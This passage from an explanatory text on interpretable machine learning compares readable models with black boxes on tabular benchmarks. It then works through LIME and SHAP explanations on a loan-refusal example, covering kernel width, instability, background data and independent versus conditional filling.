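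*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), a wider review, reached a similar conclusion. It covered 143 papers that had tried both kinds of model, on 430 datasets in all, and found neither consistently better. Neural networks tended to perform better on larger datasets and those with more features, though their advantage had narrowed over the years. But most of the networks were of a basic type, and boosted trees and, more recently, tabular foundation models are stronger competitors on tabular data. A tabular foundation model is a large network trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. It takes a new dataset's labelled rows as input and predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training.

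TabArena, a continuously updated benchmark, includes all of these. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how 51 datasets were chosen by hand from 1,053 and rates models with the Elo system from chess. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about ten datasets for every one it loses. A random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standings at the end of October 2026. The last column below shows how far, on average, the lowest error on a dataset is below each model's error.

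| Model | Readable | All 51 datasets | 38 classification | 13 regression | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | no | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | no | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | no | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 | 17.8% |
| EBM | yes | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | no | 1,173 | 1,185 | 1,183 | 22.7% |
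| Linear model | yes | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

All but the foundation model are the tuned versions, which combine several settings of the same method.

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, but Elo counts wins and ignores their size. The shortfalls suggest that the EBM's error is only about 4% higher than LightGBM's, or roughly 0.156 instead of 0.150. This is approximate because averages of percentages don't convert exactly. With default settings, the difference disappears. The EBM scores 1,192, LightGBM 1,184 and XGBoost 1,209. The EBM also scores higher than the random forest, the kind of black box used in both the heart-failure prototype and the German credit study in the previous section.

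The gap is wider for predicting quantities (regression) than for predicting categories (classification), though the regression evidence comes from only 13 datasets. *FlagGAM* (2026), an additive model built from one-feature rules, fits this pattern. It was competitive with other readable models at classification but did worse than EBMs and tree ensembles at predicting Californian house prices and wine quality.

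Foundation models have changed the comparison more than anything else. The top ten entries on TabArena are all foundation models, and by the same rough calculation, the EBM's error is about 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's. *TabTune* (2025) reported that earlier foundation models were typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. When Rudin wrote that there was often no significant difference on structured data, she was comparing readable models with boosted trees, random forests and neural networks. Her claim still holds up fairly well against boosted trees for classification, but it is much harder to defend against the best models of 2026.

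Researchers are trying to make readable models more accurate by using foundation models to build them. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, fit one linear model to a foundation model's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, they use the foundation model to find similar training examples, then fit a second linear model that corrects the first one's errors on those examples. The two linear models together make the prediction, so their weights describe the calculation exactly. Over 386 classification tests, the method was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model TabICLv2, and it beat the boosted-tree program CatBoost in 266 tests.

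That is a small loss, but the result is only partly readable. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that an applicant could see the weights used for their score but not why the foundation model picked those past borrowers for comparison. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) predict with a weighted average of past outcomes. Their model matched existing foundation models on 55 datasets, but its weights also depend on the output of an opaque network. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses the foundation model only to choose which interactions a GAM should include, so the finished GAM can make predictions without it.

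### Text and images

This evidence doesn't apply to text and images, where the gap in accuracy is large. Income means the same thing in every row of a table, but the top-left pixel may show sky in one photograph and fur in the next. An additive model gives each pixel its own curve, but moving the subject slightly changes nearly all the pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a linear model of the raw pixels classifies roughly 40% correctly, while the best neural networks classify more than 99% correctly.

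Rudin accepts that deep learning has a major advantage here, but argues that designers can make part of a network readable. In one design, the network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. This network was about as accurate as the networks it was based on. A person can see which parts it matched, but the similarity measure still comes from a deep network. For most work with text and images, the practical choice is between black boxes.

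### Measuring the gap and pricing it

For tabular data, the benchmarks are a rough guide to the gap, which could be larger, smaller or reversed on the analyst's own dataset. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and decision trees, then trying GAMs and more complex models in turn, and measuring the gain at each step. Several kinds of readable model are worth trying. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, led fairly consistently at regression, but no method was reliably best at classification.

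The black boxes should get as much tuning as the readable models and should include a foundation model, or the gap between the two kinds will look smaller than it is. Before the final comparison, someone who knows the field should check the readable model's curves for faults like the asthma effect. If there are any, part of the black box's apparent advantage may come from the same fault.

The final comparison needs data that wasn't used to train or choose either model. Suppose the lender tests an EBM and a black box on 2,000 past applications whose outcomes it knows. The models disagree on 120 of them, and the black box is right on 70 of these and the EBM on the other 50. The black box is therefore ahead by 20 in 2,000, or 1 percentage point. The standard error of this difference is about √120 / 2,000, or 0.55 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 2.1 points.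 The black box is probably more accurate, but the test doesn't rule out that the two are equally accurate.

If the lender handles 10,000 applications a year, a gap of 1 point means about 100 more mistakes with the EBM. At an average cost of €400 each, that is €40,000 a year, or €4 per application. The lender has to decide whether reasons that come directly from the model, and a better chance of noticing its faults, are worth that much. For most lenders they probably are, because a single dispute over a refusal can be expensive. The €4 doesn't include the harm mistakes do to applicants, such as creditworthy people who don't get a loan.

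High stakes can be a reason to choose a black box if it is more accurate, because each mistake does more harm. In a cancer-screening programme for a million people, a readable model that was 1 percentage point less accurate would give 10,000 more wrong results, and a hospital could reasonably choose the black box. It should then publish both models' accuracy, as Rudin proposes, so that others can judge whether the gain justified the choice. It can also run both models and have a doctor review the cases on which they disagree.

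## Producing a LIME explanation

A lender that chooses a black-box model still has to explain individual scores. One way is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains a score using the weights of a simple model, called a surrogate, that approximates the black box near one input.

### The algorithm

The analyst first divides the input into components that a person can understand and that can be present or absent. In a text these are usually words, in an image patches of similar pixels, and in a loan application facts such as "has a steady job". They need not be the features the model itself uses. The procedure is then:

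1. Describe the input as a row of 1s, with one for each component.
2. Make a copy by switching some of the 1s to 0 at random, and translate it into something the model accepts, such as the same text without those words.
3. Run the model on the copy and record the output. Repeat this, usually thousands of times.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
5. Select the K components that best account for the outputs, and fit a linear formula to them using those weights.

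For a classifier, the output is the probability of one class, so explaining a second class requires a second formula.

Ribeiro and colleagues express the goal as

Explanation = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, x is the input, and g is a candidate surrogate from a family G of readable models. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For a linear surrogate,

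L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over all the copies. Each copy appears as z′, the row of 1s and 0s, and as z, the version the model accepts. D is the distance between the copy and the original. The function πₓ, an exponential kernel, equals 1 for an exact copy and approaches 0 as the distance grows. The kernel width σ sets how quickly it falls. Ω is 0 for a surrogate with at most K components and infinite for any other, which rules out longer explanations.

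Testing every possible set of K components would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use the Lasso, a regression method that penalises large weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. They relax the penalty until K components have nonzero weights, then refit those weights without the penalty.

### The loan example at different kernel widths

The refused applicant has three components: "steady job", "no savings" and "past default". Switching off "no savings" gives the applicant savings. There are only eight possible copies, which are the eight rows of the loan table, so the analyst can use all of them instead of a random sample. If they all count equally, the best linear formula is the additive score from the previous section, rewritten for these components:

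Surrogate score = 0.3 + 0.4 (steady job) − 0.2 (no savings) − 0.1 (past default)

If the kernel is so narrow that only the original and copies with a single change count, each weight is the effect of making that change, with the sign reversed. The weights are then +0.2 for the steady job, −0.4 for no savings and −0.1 for the past default. The leading feature is now savings instead of the job, although the model and the applicant are the same.

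Between these extremes, the weights depend on how much a changed copy counts. If D² is the number of changes, a copy with one change has the weight q = exp(−1/σ²), and copies that keep a given component hold a share p = 1/(1 + q) of the total weight. The explanation's weight for the job is then 0.6 − 0.4p, and its weight for no savings is −0.4p. The weight for the past default stays at −0.1 because the default doesn't interact with anything.

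| Kernel width σ | Weight of a copy with one change | Steady job | No savings | Surrogate's score for the applicant | Local fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 1.00 | +0.40 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| 1.84 | 0.74 | +0.37 | −0.23 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.33 | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 0.66 | 0.10 | +0.24 | −0.36 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| near 0 | near 0 | +0.20 | −0.40 | 0.30 | near 1 |

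The last column gives R², the share of the variation in the copies' scores that the surrogate reproduces, with closer copies counting for more. The second row corresponds to the default in the usual LIME software. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default width as ¾√n for n features, which is 1.30 here. The software takes the square root of the kernel, so a width of 1.30 has the same effect as a σ of 1.84.

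The top row shows each feature's average effect across all applicants, and the bottom row shows its effect for this applicant. Both are correct, but only the bottom row is much use in a refusal letter. A lender using the default, which is close to the top row, would tell the applicant that the most important factor was their job, even though it had counted in their favour.

### Choosing the kernel width

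The default is wide for larger tables too. When the features are numbers, a random copy typically has about three-quarters of them changed, yet the default gives it roughly half the weight of the original, however many features there are. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes locality as a modelling assumption rather than a purely geometric choice. (One particular kernel turns LIME into a way of calculating SHAP values.)

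A kernel can also be too narrow. Almost every random copy then has a negligible weight, so a small penalty that the software adds to the regression pulls all the weights in the explanation towards zero. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, therefore recommend fairly wide kernels and consider the default satisfactory. On a model of wine quality, they found that changing the width could turn a feature's weight from negative to positive. Wide kernels make the explanation's weights steadier, but in the loan example they also put the less useful feature first.

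Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), showed that some widths produce misleading explanations. It applied a slightly simplified LIME to a model with ten features that computed 10x₁ − 10x₂. With a width of 1, the two features that mattered got weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, though the model depends on them equally strongly. With a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. The later paper showed that the default version of LIME doesn't lose features of a linear model in this way, because its weights for such a model don't depend on the width. For other models, the best check is to halve and double the width. If the leading features or their signs change, the analyst should either report the range or choose a width that suits the question and say so.

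### Random copies and repeated runs

When an input has more than about a dozen components, LIME has to rely on a random sample of the possible altered copies, so two runs can give different explanations. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) explained one prediction of a breast-cancer model 100 times, using 1,000 copies and selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. The Lasso makes the problem worse, because when two features are almost tied, a small change in the sample can decide which one it selects.

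Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the weights settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. The usual software takes 5,000 copies by default, but a narrow kernel can need far more. If an input has 20 components and each has an even chance of being switched off, only about one copy in 52,000 has exactly one change, so a sample of 5,000 will usually contain none. *GLIME* (2023) gives a number of copies that is enough to guarantee accuracy with this kind of sampling. That number grows exponentially with the number of components and as the kernel narrows, though fewer copies may be enough in practice. *GLIME* proposes drawing the copies close to the input instead.

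Zhou and colleagues instead determine the number of copies as the program runs. Before adding each feature, the program estimates whether that feature would still rank above the runner-up in a fresh sample. If not, it draws more copies and starts again. The number of copies needs an upper limit, since two equally important features would otherwise keep the program running forever.

Analysts can detect this instability by running LIME several times on the same prediction. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, used ten runs per case and measured how much the weights varied. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, but Sokol and Flach (2020) point out in *LIMEtree* that this gives only an illusion of stability. Published results can also differ because researchers use different settings.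 *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 perturbed copies and a kernel width of 0.1, so its results may not apply to LIME's default settings.

### Dividing numbers into ranges

For numerical features, LIME usually replaces exact values with ranges, so that an explanation can refer to "income between €30,000 and €42,000". By default, it divides each feature into four ranges, each containing a quarter of the training data. To make a copy, it picks a range at random for each feature and draws a value from within it. The surrogate's only input for each feature is whether the copy is in the same range as the original. According to *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), a weight therefore shows how being inside the range compares with being outside it, not the effect of a small increase in the feature.

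Suppose a model's output equals one feature, whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and split into four equal ranges. A person with a value of 55 is in the range 50–75, where the average output is 62.5. The average over the other three ranges is about 45.8, so the weight is the difference, +16.7. For a person with a value of 45, the same calculation gives −16.7. With five equal ranges, both people are in the range 40–60. The average output is 50 both inside and outside that range, so the weight is zero for both.

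Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this on a linear model with ten features. Changing from four ranges to five reduced every weight to nearly zero for a case in the middle of the data. They also showed that any two cases in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from random variation, while two very similar cases on either side of a boundary can get quite different ones. An analyst should therefore try a different number of ranges, and be suspicious of the explanation when a value is close to a boundary. The analyst can also turn the ranges off, but the explanation then depends more on the kernel to keep it local.

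Ranges can also give a feature a weight when small changes to it don't affect the model's output. Suppose a model adds points only for people aged 50 to 60 with a middle income. For a 55-year-old with a very high income, small changes to age or income don't affect the score. LIME can still give age a positive weight, because some copies keep the age but get a middle income. Garreau and von Luxburg found such artefacts with tree models, though they expect them to be less visible when there are many features.

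Their theory also supports LIME in two respects. If a model ignores a feature, LIME gives that feature a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. If the model is a sum of one-feature curves, each feature's weight depends only on that feature's curve. Both guarantees assume that LIME fits all the components rather than selecting K of them.

### Filling in what is absent

LIME can switch off a word in a text by deleting it, but it has to replace other kinds of components with something else. For tables, it draws each feature separately, so a copy may describe a 22-year-old who has had the same job for 30 years. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists this disregard for dependencies between features among LIME's main limitations. The training data didn't include such people, so the model's scores for them may be arbitrary, but these unrealistic copies affect the explanation as much as realistic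 ones at the same distance. Reading a few dozen copies is an easy way to see how common the unrealistic ones are.

To hide a patch of an image, the software usually fills it with its average colour. Sokol and Flach tested this on a photograph that a neural network had classified as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. When they hid everything except the patch LIME had ranked highest, the probability was still 77% with average colours but fell to 9% with black. The two most important patches also swapped ranks when they reran LIME with black. Average colours often leave outlines visible, and a patch of snow filled with its average colour still looks like snow. If two reasonable fillings give different explanations, the analyst can't attribute the result to the model alone.

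### The number of components and the quality of the fit

An explanation with a small K is easy to read but can leave out something essential. In the loan example with equal weights and K = 1, LIME would select the steady job, so the explanation for a refusal would contain only a point in the applicant's favour. A large K produces a list that few people will read. An analyst can raise K by a few components, and if the new ones have weights close to those already listed, the original cut-off was arbitrary.

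Even with every component included, a linear formula may approximate the model badly. R² is the usual check, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users a similar estimate. A low value means the weights describe the model poorly even near the input. A high value is less informative, because R² measures fit over whatever region the kernel covers and can't show whether that region is the right one. In the loan example, R² is 0.84 for the surrogate that puts the job first, although that surrogate gives the applicant a score of 0.40 and the model gives 0.30. Comparing the two scores for the original input takes one more line of code and would catch this error.

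Some model behaviour can't be explained by any surrogate built on the chosen components. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole photograph, so the presence or absence of particular patches can't explain the label.

### Variants and what they repair

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, reviewed nearly 50 variants of LIME. They sorted them by the step each one changes and by five problems: explanations that aren't local enough, surrogates that fit badly, results that are hard to read, instability and slowness. Some of the main repairs are:

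| Problem | Variant | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Different results in different runs | S-LIME | adds copies until the selection settles |
| | DLIME | uses real cases from a similar group instead of random copies |
| | BayLIME | can combine the sample with prior knowledge about the weights |
| Arbitrary kernel width | OptiLIME | searches for a width that balances stability and fit |
| Too few close copies | GLIME | draws copies near the input |
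| Linear formula fits badly | QLIME | fits a quadratic formula |
| | LIMEtree | fits a decision tree |
| Unrealistic copies | MeLIME, GMM-LIME | draw copies from an estimate of how real data are distributed |
| Patches that cut across objects | DSEG-LIME | uses a separate image model to find meaningful segments |

Most repairs to LIME have drawbacks. DLIME needs training data, which an outside auditor may not have. OptiLIME chooses a width without taking into account whether the user wants to understand one applicant or the model's general behaviour. LIMEtree could represent the interaction between job and savings exactly, but it produces a tree instead of a short list of weights.

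It is also hard to tell which variant is best. Knab and colleagues found published code for only about half of them, and many papers compared their variant only with the original LIME. New variants continue to appear. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* combines sampling closer to the instance with a nonlinear surrogate, and it fitted three kinds of classifier better than LIME did on diabetes and wine data. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear formula with a tree-shaped neural network. It is better to use the checks above to identify the problem with an explanation before choosing a variant.

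### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on classifiers whose workings they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per review. On average, LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of the words the classifiers had used. This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words in simple models, but weaker evidence that the weights it gives them are right.

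Ribeiro and colleagues then returned to the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". It was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on 1,638 web pages about atheism and Christianity they had collected separately. A second version, trained after they removed many of the misleading words, was 88.6% accurate on the posts and 69.0% accurate on the web pages. Anyone choosing by accuracy on the posts would therefore have picked the version that did worse on the web pages. The researchers showed people recruited online explanations from both versions, with six words for each of six posts, and most people picked the second version. They did so most often when an algorithm had chosen posts whose explanations together covered many important words. A simpler method of finding influential words also worked well, so the benefit did not depend entirely on LIME.

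In another experiment, people with no training in machine learning read explanations from the worse classifier and marked words for removal. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers were considerably more accurate on the web pages. The participants could easily spot irrelevant words without understanding the model.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. These included a husky in snow misclassified as a wolf and a wolf without snow misclassified as a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

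| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and nearly half the students had already suspected the snow. The experiment also did not test whether explanations would have preserved the students' trust in a good classifier. Sokol and Flach doubt LIME's finding about the snow because snow replaced with its average colour still resembles snow. This criticism of the method is fair, but the flaw would tend to make LIME understate the importance of snow, and the classifier's predictions on 60 other pictures followed the snow regardless of the animal.

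The experiments show that LIME can help people find a large fault when the responsible component is obviously irrelevant. They don't show that a model with sensible-looking explanations is sound. The asthma effect in the pneumonia data would be harder to notice, because asthma is a reasonable input for such a model and only the sign of its weight would look wrong.

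## Computing SHAP values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference between the model's average score and the refused applicant's score among the features. It uses the payoff-sharing rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, with the features as the players and the difference as the payoff. SHAP values add up to that difference, whereas the weights in a LIME explanation don't have to add up to the model's score. With the default kernel, LIME's surrogate gave the applicant 0.37 instead of the model's 0.30.

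### Averaging over every order

Suppose a loan officer learns the facts about an applicant one at a time. At first, the officer's best guess at the score is the average for all applicants, 0.35. If the first fact is the steady job, the guess rises to 0.55, the average for applicants who have one. The lack of savings then lowers it to 0.35, and the past default lowers it to 0.30, the actual score. In this order, the job contributes +0.20, the lack of savings −0.20 and the default −0.05.

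A feature's contribution depends on the order in which the officer learns the features. If the officer learns about the savings first, the guess falls only to 0.25, and the job then raises it only to 0.35, because in this model a job adds less to the guess for someone without savings. Nothing about the model makes one order more correct than another, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average contribution over all orders.

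The calculation needs the average score for every coalition, meaning every set of facts the officer might already know:

| Known facts | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.35 |
| job | 0.55 |
| no savings | 0.25 |
| default | 0.30 |
| job, no savings | 0.35 |
| job, default | 0.50 |
| no savings, default | 0.20 |
| all three | 0.30 |

Three facts can come in six orders. Each contribution is the difference between two rows of the table above.

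| Order | Job | No savings | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| job, savings, default | +0.20 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| job, default, savings | +0.20 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| default, job, savings | +0.20 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| savings, job, default | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| savings, default, job | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| default, savings, job | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| **Average** | **+0.15** | **−0.15** | **−0.05** |

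The total is 0.35 + 0.15 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.30.

Listing the orders soon becomes impractical, since ten features have more than three million. But many orders put the same features before a given one, so the usual formula groups them by coalition:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (M − |C| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here φᵢ is the value of feature i, M is the number of features, and |C| is the number of features in coalition C. The sum runs over every coalition without i. v(C) is the average score when only the features in C are known, so the second bracket is what feature i adds to that coalition's score. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. For the job, the formula gives ⅓ × 0.20 + ⅙ × 0.10 + ⅙ × 0.20 + ⅓ × 0.10 = 0.15, as before.

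### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Other rules could also divide the difference so that the parts add up. Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley's rule by three properties:

- Local accuracy: the starting value plus all the features' values equals the model's output for this input.
- Missingness: a feature that is missing from the input gets a value of zero. This has no effect if every applicant's file is complete.
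- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the feature's value doesn't fall.

Lundberg and Lee's theorem states that only Shapley values have all three properties, which is slightly wrong. The proof relies on an older result from game theory that also requires symmetry, which means that two features must get the same value if they add the same amount to every coalition. Lundberg and Lee thought symmetry followed from consistency, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample and proves the theorem with symmetry added.

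Without the symmetry requirement, an analyst could always reveal the job first, then the savings, then the default, and never average over other orders. The values would be +0.20, −0.20 and −0.05. They add up, and the method is consistent. But when two features raise a score only in combination, this method gives all the credit to the one it reveals second.

Lundberg and Lee tested whether people divide credit in this way. They told 52 people about three men who had answered five, four and no questions correctly and shared a profit of $5, set by the highest score. Shapley's rule gives the men $3, $2 and nothing, and the participants' most common answer agreed with SHAP much better than with the other methods tested. This suggests that people find the rule fair, but it doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful to a model.

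The theorem doesn't specify what v(C) should be. Most models can't calculate a score with a blank in place of the savings, so the analyst has to decide how to fill the blank before the theorem applies. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show that different ways of doing this give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That slightly overstates the problem, because once two analysts agree on how to fill the blanks, the theorem still determines how to divide an interaction such as the one between job and savings.

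### Choosing the background

SHAP fills the blanks with values from a set of examples called the background data. The example above used all eight kinds of applicant. The lender could instead use only the approved applicants, all of whom have a job and savings and half of whom have a default. The average score is then 0.75. Learning that the applicant has a job changes nothing, because everyone in the background has one.

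| Background | Start | Job | No savings | Default | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all applicants | 0.35 | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| approved applicants | 0.75 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.05 | 0.30 |

Both rows are correct. The first explains why this applicant scored slightly less than the average applicant, and the second explains why the applicant scored much less than the people who got the loan. A refused applicant is more likely to want the second explanation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses ways of reading Shapley values as contrastive explanations. In such a reading, the background data determines who the applicant is compared with.

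Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, therefore recommend choosing the background to suit the question. They also show that when the analyst draws the missing values without regard to the known ones, as here, a SHAP value is an average of comparisons with individual members of the background. The table shows these comparisons for the job and the savings. (The default doesn't interact with either, so it can be left out.)

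| Compared with an applicant who has | Job | No savings |
|---|---|---|
| neither a job nor savings | +0.20 | 0 |
| savings but no job | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| a job but no savings | 0 | 0 |
| a job and savings | 0 | −0.40 |
| **Average** | **+0.15** | **−0.15** |

No single comparison gives +0.15 or −0.15. The average for savings combines two comparisons in which savings make no difference with one in which they determine the outcome. An analyst who looked at the separate comparisons would see that the background mixes very different cases. Merrick and Taly also use these comparisons to calculate confidence intervals when the background is only a sample.

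A background of thousands of rows makes the calculation slow, so analysts often use a smaller one. They can pick rows at random or use K-means, which sorts the rows into clusters and keeps only a weighted centre for each. Hwang and colleagues point out that the two methods don't estimate the same values. Random rows give an estimate of the SHAP values for the full background, while cluster centres form a different background with its own SHAP values. Sampling more coalitions won't remove this difference.

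The smallest possible background is a single reference case, often with every feature set to zero, which is seldom a neutral value. An applicant aged zero makes no sense, and *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models of physical systems, says the same of a material with zero permeability. It recommends using the mean in such cases. It also advises researchers to report the reference case with every explanation, because results from two different reference cases may be uncorrelated.

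A broad background also makes SHAP values depend on how the model treats people unlike the applicant. If the lender changed its scores only for people without a job, the refused applicant's SHAP values would change even though the applicant has a job. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by drawing the missing values from close to the input and measuring how much knowing each feature reduces the variation in the output. The result depends only on the model's behaviour near the input, but it no longer shows whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

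### Independent and conditional filling

Suppose the officer knows that the applicant has a steady job but not whether they have savings. Independent filling, which papers call "marginal" or "interventional", takes the missing value from any applicant in the background data. Conditional filling, also called "observational", takes it only from applicants who also have a steady job. The two methods give the same result in the loan example because all eight combinations are equally common, so applicants with and without a job are equally likely to have savings. In real data, people with jobs are more likely to have savings, so the methods give different results.

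*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the disagreement with an extreme case. A model has two yes/no inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its output is x₁, and it does not use x₂. In the data, however, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 1 half the time. The average output is therefore 0.5, so when both inputs are 1, their SHAP values must add up to +0.5.

With independent filling, the officer learns nothing about x₁ from x₂, so revealing x₂ leaves the expected output at 0.5. Revealing x₁ raises it to 1. The values are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, whichever feature is revealed first.

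With conditional filling, revealing x₂ = 1 also reveals that x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises to 1. The input revealed first gets the whole 0.5 increase, and the other gets nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a SHAP value of 0.25.

A feature that the model ignores can therefore have a nonzero SHAP value. This is consistent with Shapley's rule that a player who never contributes gets nothing, because the rule applies to v, the table of average scores, and x₂ does change v under conditional filling. *Null importance* (2026) concludes more generally that the meaning of a zero value depends entirely on how v is defined.

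Merrick and Taly show how this can mislead someone checking for discrimination. In their example, a removal company's model recommends hiring every man and no women. Of the applicants, 50% are men who are good at lifting, 40% are men who are not, and 10% are women who are not. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1 and the average is 0.9, so the two features divide 0.1 between them. Conditional filling gives 0.05 each to being male and lifting well, as if the model used both equally. Independent filling gives the whole 0.1 to being male.

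### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling. Because that is hard to calculate, they approximated it with independent filling, which is accurate if the features are unrelated. Other researchers then worked on better approximations. Janzing and colleagues objected that SHAP should be defined with independent filling.

Their argument depends on separating a person's actual characteristics from the numbers fed to the model. Getting a job may lead to savings, but changing the job field in the model's input doesn't alter the savings field. To find out what the model does with its inputs, the analyst should change one input and leave the rest alone, as independent filling does. This method needs no assumptions about how jobs and savings affect each other.

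The objection to independent filling is that, like LIME, it has the model score people who couldn't exist, and these possibly arbitrary scores enter the average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recounts that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional filling for risk management for this reason.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each side is right for a different kind of task, and they tested one task of each kind. In one, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the website LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent filling.

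That result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model with independent filling, a feature's SHAP value is exactly the change in the prediction from setting that feature to its average. The experiment is still a good illustration of how conditional filling gives some of the credit to features the model doesn't use, so an applicant who changes those features gains nothing.

The other task was to find which genes determine the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a related group and drop the others. Conditional filling recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to dropped genes that carried the same information. A biologist looking for genes to test would want this, since the model is only a means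 of finding them.

Elastic Net, a type of regression that spreads weight across related genes, combined with independent filling, worked about as well as estimating the conditional values. That estimation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

Conditional filling can also help an auditor. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index received credit under conditional filling, although it wasn't an input. Conditional filling could similarly reveal that a lender's model depends on ethnicity through postcodes, even though the model leaves ethnicity out. But as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it is simpler to check directly how strongly the inputs correlate with ethnicity.

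Independent filling is the better choice for a refusal letter or an audit of what the model does. Both concern the lender's model, so a method that can give credit to a field the model doesn't use is unsuitable. Independent filling still creates unrealistic cases, and an analyst who finds many of them should treat the values with caution.

Two further methods use knowledge of cause and effect. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) fills the blanks with the values that would result if someone set the known features in the real world. In the example of the copied input, x₁ and x₂ get 0.25 each if x₂ causes x₁. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) leaves out the orders that reveal an effect before its cause. If x₂ causes x₁ and the blanks are filled conditionally, x₂ gets the whole 0.5, although the model never uses it. Both methods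 need a reliable account of what causes what, which lenders rarely have.

Software increasingly uses independent filling. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), it is the default in recent versions of TreeSHAP, a fast method for tree models, while the shapr package offers several kinds of conditional filling. Conditional filling is harder because the analyst has to estimate the distribution of the absent features for every possible coalition.

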